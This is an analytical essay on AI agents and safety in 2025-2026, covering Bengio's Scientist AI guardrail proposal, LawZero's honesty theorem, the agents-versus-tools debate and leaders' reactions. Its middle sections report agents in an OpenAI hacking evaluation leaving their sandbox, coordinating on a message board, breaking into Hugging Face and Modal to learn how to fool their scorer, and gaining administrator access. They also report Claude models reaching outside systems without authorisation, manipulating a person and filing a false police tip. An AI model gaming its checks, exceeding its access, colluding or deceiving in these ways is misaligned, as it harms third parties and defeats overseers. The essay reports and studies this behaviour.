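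An agent that uses a screen and a mouse needs no special connection to each program. This makes it much more useful, but it also removes a convenient way to limit what it can do. A company can build a connection that lets an agent read invoices but not pay them, whereas an agent that logs in as an employee can do whatever the employee's account allows, unless the company restricts that account.

SpaceXAI started selling a similar product on 11 August 2026, the day after Zuckerberg's essay. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026) describes a team of "always-on agents" that share a computer in the cloud, sign in to the customer's usual tools, finish whole jobs and "only come back when something needs your approval". SpaceXAI developed the product with Cursor, which makes a popular programming tool, and used it internally first. According to a Chinese news report by 龙, *马斯克押注AI代理赛道，SpaceX AI推出Grok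 Bot，对标Anthropic与OpenAI*, the company's sales team uses the bots to look for potential customers and draft emails overnight. The bots then leave a list for people to approve in the morning. One lead bot can coordinate others that handle expenses, recruitment or software bugs.

Grok Bot is less autonomous than the company Musk described in 2025, because people still approve some of what it does. The sales team's list is a real check as long as someone reads it. But the bots pass work directly to each other, so by the time an email reaches the list, several agents may have made decisions that the approver never sees.

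### Truth-seeking AI and Scientist AI

Musk and Bengio both think a safe AI should care about what is true, or at least be built to find it. Bengio's Scientist AI has no goals and can only answer questions, whereas Musk's truth-seeking AI is also the navigator of Macrohard and the worker in Grok Bot, so it has goals and acts on them.

An agent needs more than the truth to decide what to do. In the earlier diary example, cancelling "Dr Shah, 4 pm", a cardiology appointment, to make room for dinner has a 40% chance of doing harm. Suppose two agents agree on all the facts, including this figure, and report them honestly. Both value the dinner at 10 points. The first counts the harm as a loss of 20 points, so it expects to lose 8 and gain 10, and it cancels. The second counts the harm as a loss of 50 points, so it expects to lose 20 and keeps the appointment.

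A Scientist AI guardrail with a 1% limit would block the cancellation regardless of what the agent thought of dinner. Musk would presumably answer that he wants AI to be honourable as well as truthful, and an honourable agent would check who Dr Shah was. But the patient's safety would then depend on the agent's honour, and developers have no proven way to instil honour in an AI or to confirm that they have succeeded.

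Seeking the truth is also different from telling it. A spy seeks the truth but shares it with very few people. The goal of discovering things, like any other goal, would give an AI a reason to acquire more computers and to stay switched on. An agent that badly wanted to know how a city behaves in a blackout would even have a reason to cause one. Bengio designed Scientist AI so that it has nothing to gain from better evidence, so it would have no reason to cause the blackout.

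Honesty would still help a great deal, since much of the fear about agents concerns deception. People could ask a reliably honest agent whether it planned to resist shutdown and believe the answer, which would be a better test than any company has now. But they would have to ask in time and be able to act on the answer, because an agent strong enough to resist openly would lose nothing by admitting its plan.

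Training an AI to find the truth is also hard when people disagree about it. Scientific American (2025) reported that, after the launch, users found Grok 4 often looked up Musk's posts and articles about him when they asked about contentious subjects such as immigration law. A model that does this has learned whose opinion matters, which is different from working out who is right. Scientist AI would treat a post by Musk as evidence that he wrote it, not as proof that it was true.

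## How the companies have answered the proposal for non-agentic AI

Bengio made the case for non-agentic AI to Hassabis in person when both spoke at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, a month before the Scientist AI paper came out. Hassabis gave the clearest answer on record from any of the five leaders. Most of what he said about the market has proved right, but his answer is much less convincing as a reason for a single company to do nothing.

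### The exchange at Davos

Bengio called agents "the most dangerous path". He argued that AI for science and medicine does not need to be agentic, and that even AGI might be reachable without agency. According to Business Insider's *An AI 'godfather' is raising a red flag over AI agents* (2025), he wanted non-agentic systems that could control agentic ones, along with heavy investment in monitoring and national regulation. Goldman (2026) recalls in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix* that he thought companies were building agents because "that's where they can make the fast buck".

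Whether AGI requires agency depends partly on how AGI is defined. Altman and Amodei count the ability to act as part of what they are building, so for them it does. It is harder to say whether a system that only answers questions could understand the world as well as one that acts in it.

Hassabis agreed that precautions were necessary, but said they would work only if everyone built AI the same way. He also pointed to an "economic gradient" towards agents. A company can move from an AI that recommends restaurants to one that manages a diary in small steps that each earn a little more, without anyone having to decide to give up control.

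He answers that users want AI to act as well as advise, that rivals will supply such AI if one company does not, and that restraint therefore has to be collective.

### Users want action as well as advice

This argument dates back to at least 2011, when Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI could be a tool like Google Maps, which calculates the best route and displays it. An agent would calculate the route and then drive. Karnofsky thought the tool would be extraordinarily useful and far safer. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), Gwern Branwen replied that, rather than good directions, "we want to be at our destination without doing any driving."

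Branwen's economic argument is based on Amdahl's law, the rule in computing that the slowest step limits the speed of the whole process. Suppose an AI works on a job for nine hours and a person then spends an hour checking it. Dropping the check saves a tenth of the time, which may not be worth the risk. If a better AI does the same work in six minutes, dropping the check makes the job 11 times as fast. The temptation to remove the person therefore grows as AI improves, even if the check is just as useful.

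Sales since 2025 support Hassabis too. People have bought agents in large numbers, and programmers have handed them much of their work.

The pressure is much weaker where something other than human attention limits how fast work gets done, as in the biology that Amodei hopes to speed up. One of Branwen's examples of a tool is a model that predicts which chemicals would make useful drugs and leaves doctors to run the trials. Those trials take years no matter who or what picked the chemical. So Bengio was right about medicine, at least for this kind of work. But a company that sold only this kind of AI would give up most of the market for office work and programming.

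Branwen also doubts that human checks are worth much, citing "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. At first the human partners improved on the programs' choices, but from about 2007 players increasingly won by exploiting the other side's human errors, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Chess is a favorable case for the machine, though, because the program and its human partner both aim to win. If an agent might have the wrong aim, a person who never improves its work could still be the only one to notice.

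### Rivals will supply it

Hassabis's prediction was correct, since all five companies now offer agents and anyone can download an open-source one. It was also partly self-fulfilling, because Google is one of the rivals the other four mean when they say somebody else will build agents anyway.

Competition could in principle push a company toward non-agentic AI. In an interview recorded on 16 April 2026 for the podcast 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin suggested to Bengio that a company losing the race might bet on Scientist AI. He argued that the leaders would risk their position by moving a fifth of their staff to an unproven method, whereas a company far behind has less to lose and might leap ahead. Bengio found this plausible, but neither of them could name a candidate. Meta had plenty of money and was behind for much of this period, but it invested in agents.

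### Restraint must be collective

Rival AI companies have cooperated when it suited them. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models for safety problems that their own tests might have missed, according to Bloomberg's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). By April 2026, they and Google were sharing information about Chinese competitors that extracted results from their models, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026).

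These cases show that the companies can talk to one another and act together within months. But the testing involved very little sacrifice, and stopping copycats protects their revenue. Neither required a company to withhold something its customers wanted, as a ban on agents would.

Bengio largely agrees with Hassabis that companies are caught in a prisoner's dilemma. He told Wiblin that he would like a treaty in which countries promise to develop advanced AI safely, share its benefits, and not use it to dominate others. He and Hassabis differ over what a company should do before such a treaty exists.

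Giving up agents would be expensive for a company acting alone, and everyone would still be exposed to other companies' agents. But it would reduce the risk somewhat. If each of the five companies had an independent 2% chance of losing control of its agents, the chance of at least one doing so would be 9.6%, or 7.8% if one company abstained. The real reduction would probably be smaller, because customers would move to the other four and give them more money to build with.

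A company can add a guardrail to its own agents without anybody else's consent. Anthropic already pays to run a separate classifier that blocks help with biological weapons, whether or not its competitors do the same. Hassabis's claim about collective restraint is therefore a persuasive argument against abandoning agents, but it doesn't explain why a company would wait for its rivals before checking its own agents more carefully.

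### Do agents also think better?

Branwen's second argument is a more serious objection to Bengio's proposal. He argues that even someone who wanted only answers would get better ones from an agent, because learning involves choices. A medical trial with a fixed design might give each of two drugs to 500 patients. If researchers instead adjust the trial as results come in, they can often stop much earlier, with fewer patients on the worse drug. An AI that chooses what to study, how long to think and which experiment to run next has the same advantage over one that takes whatever data it is given.

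He adds what he calls a trivial proof that an agent can do anything a tool can, and sometimes more, because it can always decline to act and just answer the question.

The proof assumes that the agent will use its abilities to give the best answer. An agent with its own goals might know the best answer and give a different one, which is what Bengio fears.

Bengio answers the broader argument by saying that some choices, such as thinking longer about a hard question, happen inside the computation and require no preference about the outside world. In the 2026 version of Scientist AI, one component proposes possible reasons for an answer, such as the steps of a proof, and the predictor estimates how likely each is to be true. Ordinary code that people can inspect handles searches and tool use. Bengio also thinks a system trained to find the truth might be more capable than one trained to please.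 Wiblin was sceptical because companies would presumably be investing heavily in the idea if that were so.

For now, the most capable systems on sale are agents, which supports Branwen's argument, but nobody has trained a Scientist AI at a similar scale for comparison.

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, questions whether developers can choose to build a tool at all. It argues that AIs become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. One example is OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. Bengio would agree about current training methods, but his answer depends on finding a different method.

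### What Bengio has heard from the companies

Bengio has described his private talks with the companies in two interviews. In January 2026 he told Goldman that many leaders of the major AI labs shared his concerns, but that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic believed they had to stay at the frontier to do any good. He suspected "motivated cognition", in which people avoid thoughts that threaten their self-image, and said he had done the same in his own career.

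Three months later he gave Wiblin a more practical explanation. He said the companies could afford to try a different method, but competition was so fierce that they put all their attention into "small incremental changes to the current recipe". He did not think bad will was the reason. He also doubted that they understood his proposal, and admitted that he had not yet published the mathematics.

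These accounts are second-hand, and Bengio has a rival proposal to promote. He did not say which leaders he meant or exactly what they told him. The gist is still credible, because Altman, Hassabis and Amodei have all said in public that powerful AI is coming whether or not their own company builds it. The remark about motivated cognition may be true, but it is harder to use as evidence because, as Wiblin pointed out, critics can say the same of people who work on AI safety.

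Altman and Amodei do not appear to have answered the proposal directly in public. Altman came closest at TED, when Anderson cited Bengio's warning, but Altman talked about making agents safe rather than about non-agentic AI. It is less clear whether Zuckerberg, Musk or senior staff at the companies have replied, since a passing remark on a podcast is easy to miss.

The companies' silence is weak evidence that none of them is seriously building a non-agentic alternative, because a company that was would have good reason to tell regulators and customers. It does not show that any leader has rejected the idea, or even heard of it. Chief executives ignore most research proposals, and until July 2026 this one had no full mathematical argument for them to answer.

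The companies have answered one of Bengio's points through their actions. In the April interview, his most urgent request to their staff was not to use an untrusted AI system to design the next generation. He called doing so "the most crazy, dangerous bet". Five months later, OpenAI announced that it had built its automated research intern.

### A guardrail first, then an agent

Bengio is pursuing the work through LawZero, a non-profit he launched in June 2025. In *Introducing LawZero*, he wrote that he created it to put safety ahead of commercial interests. LawZero's immediate plan is now much easier for the companies to accept than a future without agents.

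When Wiblin asked whether Scientist AI was still meant to be non-agentic, Bengio said he could have explained himself better. He had concentrated on predictors without goals, although "the world is demanding and building" agents. He now described two stages. First, a non-agentic predictor would improve the guardrails companies already use around their agents. Then LawZero would use the same predictor to build its own agent.

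This change in 2026 was more in emphasis than in goal, though it added a method. Bengio had already mentioned a path towards safe agents in his April 2025 talk, and that spring he told a conference in Montréal that non-agentic AI should eventually help developers build them, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio warns of “catastrophic risks” of agentic AI*.

The method uses the predictor to evaluate possible actions. Suppose the diary manager has to arrange Friday's dinner. A short program lists the possible actions and uses the predictor to estimate how likely each is to get the user their dinner and how likely it is to cause harm. Cancelling "Dr Shah, 4 pm" might have a 95% chance of success and a 40% chance of harm, compared with 80% and 0.1% for booking a later table. The program rejects any action with more than a 1% chance of harm and picks the remaining one most likely to succeed,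 so it books the later table.

Together, the program and the predictor are an agent by Bengio's own definition, since they have goals, intelligence and the ability to act. But the goals are in the program, where anyone can read them, and the predictor still has no goals.

One difficulty is that a program searching for the best plan will also find the predictor's mistakes. If it considers 10,000 plans, 1,000 of them harmful, and the predictor wrongly approves one harmful plan in a hundred, ten will get through. If those ten look like the quickest ways to reach the goal, the program will choose one of them. According to *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, a summary of the April interview, the same model would serve as both agent and guardrail. The agent would then have no separate guardrail to get around, but a single error can lead the model both to recommend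 a harmful plan and to approve it.

LawZero had little money for this work at first. It started with US$30 million and had raised more than US$35 million by August 2025 (Hemmadi, 2025, *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*). According to LawZero, the chipmaker NVIDIA donated computing resources in July 2026, and Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million on 16 September (LawZero, 2026). Some of that money will pay for dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada (*Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, 2026).

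Even the full amount is less than Meta planned to spend on computing on an average day in 2026. Bengio has said that a Scientist AI as large as the leading models would cost billions.

LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail for systems such as Claude and Gemini, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. LawZero does not appear to have a partnership with Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. In The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, a LawZero staff member named the Canadian company Cohere as a possible partner.

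### The July 2026 guarantee

LawZero released its theory paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, on 2 July 2026. In it, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue that their training method is very unlikely to produce a predictor that pursues hidden goals. By "disinterested" they mean that the predictor has no stake in the effects of its answers.

The method keeps the 2025 distinction between what people write and what is true. It also turns the earlier ban on feedback from the outside world into a formal rule called consequence-invariance, which forbids developers to train or select a predictor according to the effects of its answers. For example, a published forecast that a bank will fail can start a run on the bank and so cause the failure it predicted. If developers kept whichever version of the predictor had the best record after release, they would favour versions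 that cause bank runs. Under the rule, they compare versions using only a fixed set of data. They can add the bank's failure to the data for a later training run, but only as one more event to explain.

A guardrail then compares the probability of harm if the system releases an answer with the probability if it withholds it. The authors measure the difference in log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p is log(p / (1 − p)):

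added risk = log-odds of harm if released − log-odds of harm if withheld

On this scale, going from one chance in a million to one in 100,000 adds about 2.3, the same as going from one in 1,000 to one in 100. The guardrail can therefore react when a catastrophe becomes ten times as likely, even though it remains rare. If the added risk reaches a set limit, the system gives no answer.

The authors call a predictor dangerous if, despite the guardrail, it would add more than an acceptable amount of risk over its whole period of use. They prove that

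probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

The definition of R starts with a huge number of hypothetical predictors with random settings, sorted into groups with similar training scores. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R is one in a trillion and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a billion. If C could be as high as a trillion, the theorem's upper limit on the probability would be 100%.

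The proof takes only a few lines of algebra, so the argument depends mainly on whether R and C are small. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users before the harm was done. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 1 in 10^20,000. They argue that C should also be small because nothing in the training rewards a predictor for being dangerous.

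Bengio and colleagues stress that the chatbot figures are only an illustration and that the theorem does not assume independence. Independence would be a poor assumption because errors in a neural network often have a common cause. A predictor that had learned to treat flattery as harmless might make all 10,000 errors through that one flaw. R could still be small, but multiplying 1% by itself 10,000 times would not show that. Bengio and colleagues accept that neither R nor C can be calculated directly in practice. Testers could show that R is too large by finding many dangerous predictors, but finding none would not prove that it is small.

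The guarantee also leaves out several ways in which things could go wrong:

- The predictor makes an honest mistake because it had too little data or computing power.
- Someone uses an honest predictor to do harm, or tricks it with malicious queries.
- Several predictors interact.
- Developers build an agent on top of the predictor.

The paper states what the data preparation must achieve but does not supply a finished algorithm for it. It also requires developers to train the predictor from scratch instead of starting from an existing language model. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that honesty requires changing only the training objective and the data, but a company that converted Claude or Gemini would not get the guarantee. To get it, the company would have to pay for a second large model.

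*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a critical post, raises another problem. If someone asked how to cure cancer, the honest answer might include building an agent to do it. The guardrail could withhold that answer, and so refuse to help cure cancer, if it predicted that people might use the advice in harmful ways. A customer could then take the same question to a less cautious company.

### Does the revision answer the demand for agents?

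Bengio has conceded to Hassabis that people want agents, and he no longer asks companies to persuade their customers to settle for advice. He still disputes that these agents must be trained by rewarding results, which he thinks is how hidden goals arise.

A guardrail is the use of non-agentic AI that most easily fits the demand for agents, because companies can keep selling them. But that also leaves untrustworthy agents in use, and safety then depends on catching their harmful actions one at a time. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) promotes the predictor as ideal for this job, but a company would still need to connect it to every important action and block the actions it rejects. Customers dislike being interrupted by a guardrail as much as by a person.

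An agent built from the honest predictor would answer Hassabis if it worked as well as its competitors. It could book users' dinners, and the first company to offer it would not have to wait for a treaty. LawZero describes such agents as current research, and its theorem does not cover them. Companies can no longer dismiss the proposal because customers want AI that acts, but until such an agent exists, they can reasonably doubt that it will be fast, capable and affordable.

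## What the leaders said after AI agents attacked outside systems in 2026

Nine days after LawZero released its theory paper, hundreds of OpenAI agents began attacking another company's computers without being asked. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, who had mostly described loss of control as a future possibility, now had a real case to explain.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The main one, a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, ran without many of the safeguards used in its products. Each agent had to break into practice software and bring back a short string of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another.

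Many of the tasks may have had no solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident. Agents stuck on such tasks set up a shared message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used it between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, running code on dozens of its servers and obtaining a limited amount of private data.

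Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks, but they expected the automatic scorer to check their method as well, which it did not. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it, rather than to steal answers.

One agent recognised that Hugging Face was outside its task and paused, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" on the board. Others refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. In the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds that the agents seldom seemed to want to deceive people, although they put a lot of work into deceiving the scorer.

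OpenAI was slow to notice. One of its teams had seen agents using a message board in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in early July did not know what that meant. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. A security alert at OpenAI went off only on 19 July, the same day agents also gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. OpenAI admitted its part on 21 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs the company missed or failed to act on.

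METR's findings are the best independent evidence, but they have limits. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied on AI agents, which they called "often-unreliable", to read roughly 1,300 very long transcripts. They did not examine OpenAI's safeguards or check the company's own report, so OpenAI is the only source for its claims about the safeguards.

In *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, Higgins (2026) argues that the agents were poorly restricted rather than "hacking", and that commentators had uncritically accepted a story that makes the industry's products look powerful. He is right about the restrictions, as OpenAI concedes. But the agents did enter another company's systems without permission, and some agents' reasoning described this as unauthorised.

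### Incidents before and after

Agents at OpenAI had been getting round their restrictions for weeks before the attack. OpenAI says the first entry on an earlier message board appeared on 12 May, during a training run. Two weeks later an agent reached the internet without permission. By 4 July the agents had created so much activity that an internal service stopped working.

In addition to the attack on Hugging Face, on 9 July an agent looking for solutions to its task gained control of part of an application that a customer was running on Modal, another cloud platform for AI. The agent found nothing useful there, but the application gave it a base for later attacks. OpenAI says the July events did not affect its products or its own customers' data.

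The Chinese news report *谷歌首席科学家警告：AI智能体攻击事件是“早期预警信号”* (刘, 2026) describes three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July. Claude models had reached the real systems of three organisations without authorisation during security tests, and a model had invented an online identity and tried to manipulate a person into approving malicious code. In October Anthropic disclosed that Claude, while testing its abilities on randomly chosen web pages, had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, which the police website's spam filter caught. Claude's instructions had restricted some actions but had not mentioned submitting forms, so this looks more like a gap in the rules than an attempt to get round them.

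The problem extends beyond these two companies. METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder.

Governments have started to respond. The European Commission's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information in October, as 刘 reports, and can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue for serious failings. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026). OpenAI's account of the signs it missed may help the state argue this. The case may show whether liability makes companies careful, as Zuckerberg hopes.

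### Altman's reactions

In his first statement, on 21 July, Altman said, "We had a significant security incident during evaluation of our models" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). OpenAI said the main lesson was that security and safety "must keep pace with rapidly advancing capabilities" (ABC7 News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*).

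Soon afterward, on the podcast Invest Like the Best, he called it "the first security incident that I have felt very viscerally" and said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare. Forkast, which quotes these remarks, notes that in 2023 he dismissed an open letter calling for a pause as "missing most technical nuance".

In the same month Altman told another podcast, Relentless, that "we are now, like, in the singularity", the point at which AI surpasses humans, and predicted that it would be "hugely positive" (both quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). A week after the disclosure, he was in Washington pushing for a speedy rollout of OpenAI's latest model, according to Axios (2026, *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot*). This suggests that the visceral feeling had not yet changed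 the release plans, though it doesn't contradict what he said about pacing, because a company can release one model quickly and take longer over the next.

On Y Combinator's podcast, Altman called the hack a "real reminder" of the stakes of "loss of control incidents" and a reason not to concentrate AI power in a few hands, according to Business Insider's *Sam Altman says the Hugging Face hack is a reminder*. The attack does not support the argument against concentration, although there are good arguments against an AI monopoly. If ten companies were running the same kind of test, it could go wrong in ten places.

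The phrase "warning shot" comes from OpenAI's unsigned report of 26 August, not from Altman. In the report, OpenAI treats the incident as evidence that capable agents without proper safeguards can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed". It promises better training, more monitoring, a faster response to alarms and "pacing capabilities when needed". The company had already paused some training, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

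On 2 September Altman told Axios that he based the case for caution on the speed of progress and on models becoming superhuman in many ways, not on the Hugging Face incident, which he described as a single event that people could project all sorts of things onto. He said "we are just sailing in unknown waters" and suspected that OpenAI would from then on be "paced by how quickly we can make progress on alignment and safety". By mid-month he was giving the incident more weight. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reports that he described it as the company's biggest single wake-up call and thought OpenAI should not train or deploy a model without a credible case that people could control it.

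Altman also said, at a Salesforce conference in September, that more accidents were going to happen and that the industry should report them publicly, as aviation does (Gizchina, 2026, *Sam Altman Says AI Accidents Are Unavoidable*). In October he told Politico that the benefits of AI justify accepting some harm (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*). Unlike airline passengers, who choose to accept some risk in exchange for travel, Hugging Face had not chosen to be part of OpenAI's test.

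Sam Altman spoke about the incident again on 18 November at the New York Times' DealBook Summit. He said he wished it had never happened, but that contact with reality was the only way OpenAI knew to make the technology safe (paraphrased from a report in Chinese by 林, 2026, *OpenAI 代理爆入侵事件 奧特曼親上火線辯護安全策略*). He added that "more caution, not less caution, is warranted" and blamed the race between companies (Katz, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*).

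His defence of gradual release does not apply well to this incident, because the research model did its damage during a test that OpenAI believed it had sealed off. A more gradual release would not have prevented it.

### Amodei, Hassabis, Musk and Zuckerberg

Amodei gave the most alarming interpretation of the incident. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) cited it as one of two reasons for slowing AI development, along with AI's growing role in building its successors. He admitted that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. But he worried that in 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents that was just as misaligned could take over "the entire internet" with a persistent network of hijacked computers, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

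Amodei assumes here that misalignment stays constant while capability rises. That is reasonable for a warning, but it is not a forecast of what will happen if companies fix some of the problem in the meantime or defenders also get better AI. He does not explain how he arrived at 6 to 12 months. He also calls the agents a "fanatically devoted collective", which describes those that gave up their own chance of success to gather information for the group, but not those that refused or those that got in one another's way and ignored requests to stop.

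He wrote that every company at the frontier should "act as if OAI-HF had happened to them", citing similar but less severe incidents at Anthropic and elsewhere. This admission deserves more weight than a general warning, because a chief executive who sells agents has little to gain from reminding customers that his own have misbehaved.

In Dublin on 14 October, Hassabis called the year's agent hacks "early warning shots" and said that bigger incidents could come within a year or two if security did not catch up, according to The News International's *AI agent hacks are 'early warning shots'* (2026). Like Amodei, he attributed the limited harm to the agents' limitations rather than to anyone's precautions, saying that today's systems were not yet powerful enough to do major damage. 刘 reports that he also wanted an international standards body and safety practices that borrow from biology and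 nuclear technology.

Musk's reaction was much shorter. "We are in the Singularity," he wrote on X, replying to a post about recent advances in AI that included the incident. The remark reflects how fast he thinks AI is moving, but does not address what a company should do.

Zuckerberg published his essay on the balance of power on 10 August, less than three weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. His theory relies on large numbers of agents keeping one another in check, and the message board offers some evidence on whether they would. Agents that OpenAI had intended to work separately began cooperating within hours, because many of them faced the same obstacle. A few resisted but didn't stop the attack. Zuckerberg could fairly reply that these agents came from one company and had no users with competing interests. A better test would use agents with different makers and users and see whether they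 still cooperated against people's wishes.

### Training, pace or agency?

The same events can support the conclusion that agents need better training and monitoring, that development should slow down, or that giving AI systems agency is itself the problem. A person could accept all three, but different evidence would favour each.

OpenAI's report makes a good case for training and monitoring. Training had rewarded some increasingly elaborate cheating, and the agents had not learned to give up on an impossible task. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and controls it uses in ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than 100-fold. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

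That monitoring had the benefit of hindsight, though, since OpenAI had improved it using what it learned from the attack. A hundredfold reduction may also not be enough. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and if 700 attackers became seven, those seven could still do harm. A single agent had started the message board. The evidence would be more convincing if outsiders gave stronger agents impossible tasks and new opportunities to cheat, and the agents stopped and reported the problem. Monitoring also helps only if people act on what it finds, and OpenAI had failed to act on several warning signs before the attack.

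The case for slowing down depends on whether agents gain abilities faster than companies learn to control them. Nearly two months passed between the first sighting of the message board and the alert that exposed the attack. The case would be stronger if each generation of agents caused worse incidents despite better safeguards, and weaker if serious incidents became rarer while capabilities kept rising. A slowdown would have to cover training and internal tests as well as public releases.

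In one sense agency was to blame, because a model that could only answer questions could not have broken into anything, and a company that built no agents would not have needed to test how well its agents could hack. Bengio goes further and traces the danger to goals that a system learns when developers reward results. Some of what happened fits his argument. He and his colleagues expect agents with almost any goal to gather resources, and OpenAI found agents that had stopped working on their own tasks and were collecting access and credentials because these might be useful to the group.

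There is also evidence to the contrary. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the models were still trying to complete a task people had given them, and that OpenAI could still shut them down. The agents that refused to join also show that a system's capabilities don't determine what it will do.

The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to investigate what "motives" drove such incidents and how training produced them. The findings would help decide between these explanations. Better training would look sufficient if cheating stopped once developers no longer rewarded it, but Bengio's explanation would become more plausible if cheating kept returning in new forms. The most direct way to compare them would be to give the same impossible tasks to an agent built from an honest predictor, but nobody has built such an agent.

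Altman and Amodei drew the first two conclusions. Hassabis came closest to the third when he said in Dublin, according to 刘, that the ability to act independently makes AI more useful and more dangerous. He asked for stronger security and international standards but did not ask for AI without that ability. Neither Altman nor Amodei proposed giving up agents in response to the attack, and Zuckerberg called for many more of them in his essay.

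However, OpenAI reported one result that supports the most modest part of Bengio's proposal. Its automatic reviewer, a separate system that checks agents' actions, was not running during the test. When OpenAI later ran it on records of the attack, the reviewer flagged many of the dangerous actions.

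## The September 2026 calls to slow AI development

In September 2026, leaders at four of the five companies said AI development should slow down. Zuckerberg disagreed and wanted each company to set its own pace. None of the four offered to give up agents, and most of their proposals would affect when companies build stronger models, not what those models may do.

The September calls used the term "pacing", which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. The term dates from *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement by 1,386 employees of the companies that train the most capable models. The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They did not ask for the slowdown itself. OpenAI and Anthropic backed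 the statement from their official accounts, according to the policy researchers Fist and Khan.

### "An Alien Mind"

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made the first of the September calls on the 6th, in *An Alien Mind* (2026). He expects recursive self-improvement because of how AI has progressed so far. In his view, AI becomes more intelligent mainly because developers train it with more computing power, and they largely discover new methods along the way. Automated research would turn computing power into progress more directly, since AI could do the research and also improve the computers it runs on. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's internal results gave him a "strong expectation" that the current speed of progress could continue until AI was improving itself. He did not describe those results, so outsiders cannot check them.

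He was worried that OpenAI was losing its best way of checking its models, chain-of-thought monitoring, which Hassabis also recommends. It works because developers reward a model for its results and don't train on its written reasoning, so training doesn't encourage the model to hide a bad plan there. But agents now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other agents, and developers have to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and at solving problems without writing it down.

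Pachocki wrote that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". Scaling means training with more computing power, so withholding it would delay stronger models. He set no threshold, and OpenAI would decide when to do so. But he also wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer". He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce shared safety standards.

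He did not offer to hold back automated research. He wrote that OpenAI concentrates on recursive self-improvement because it believes this is the only way to stay at the frontier. He added that he was not saying it was right for researchers collectively to speed up AI research. OpenAI's position is an example of the prisoners' dilemma that Hassabis described at Stanford.

Pachocki's best argument for training smarter models quickly was that people will need powerful, well-aligned AI to secure computer systems and stop rogue agents. He thinks they have only a short time to strengthen the most important systems. This is a reason to build some strong models soon, but he warned against using it as an excuse for recklessness.

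### Amodei's case for pacing

On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly. In January he had called even a substantial slowdown "fundamentally untenable".

The attack on Hugging Face was one of his two reasons. The other was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. In November METR published findings that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). In October Google DeepMind had reported no significant speed-up of its own, so the acceleration may have been much stronger at some companies than at others.

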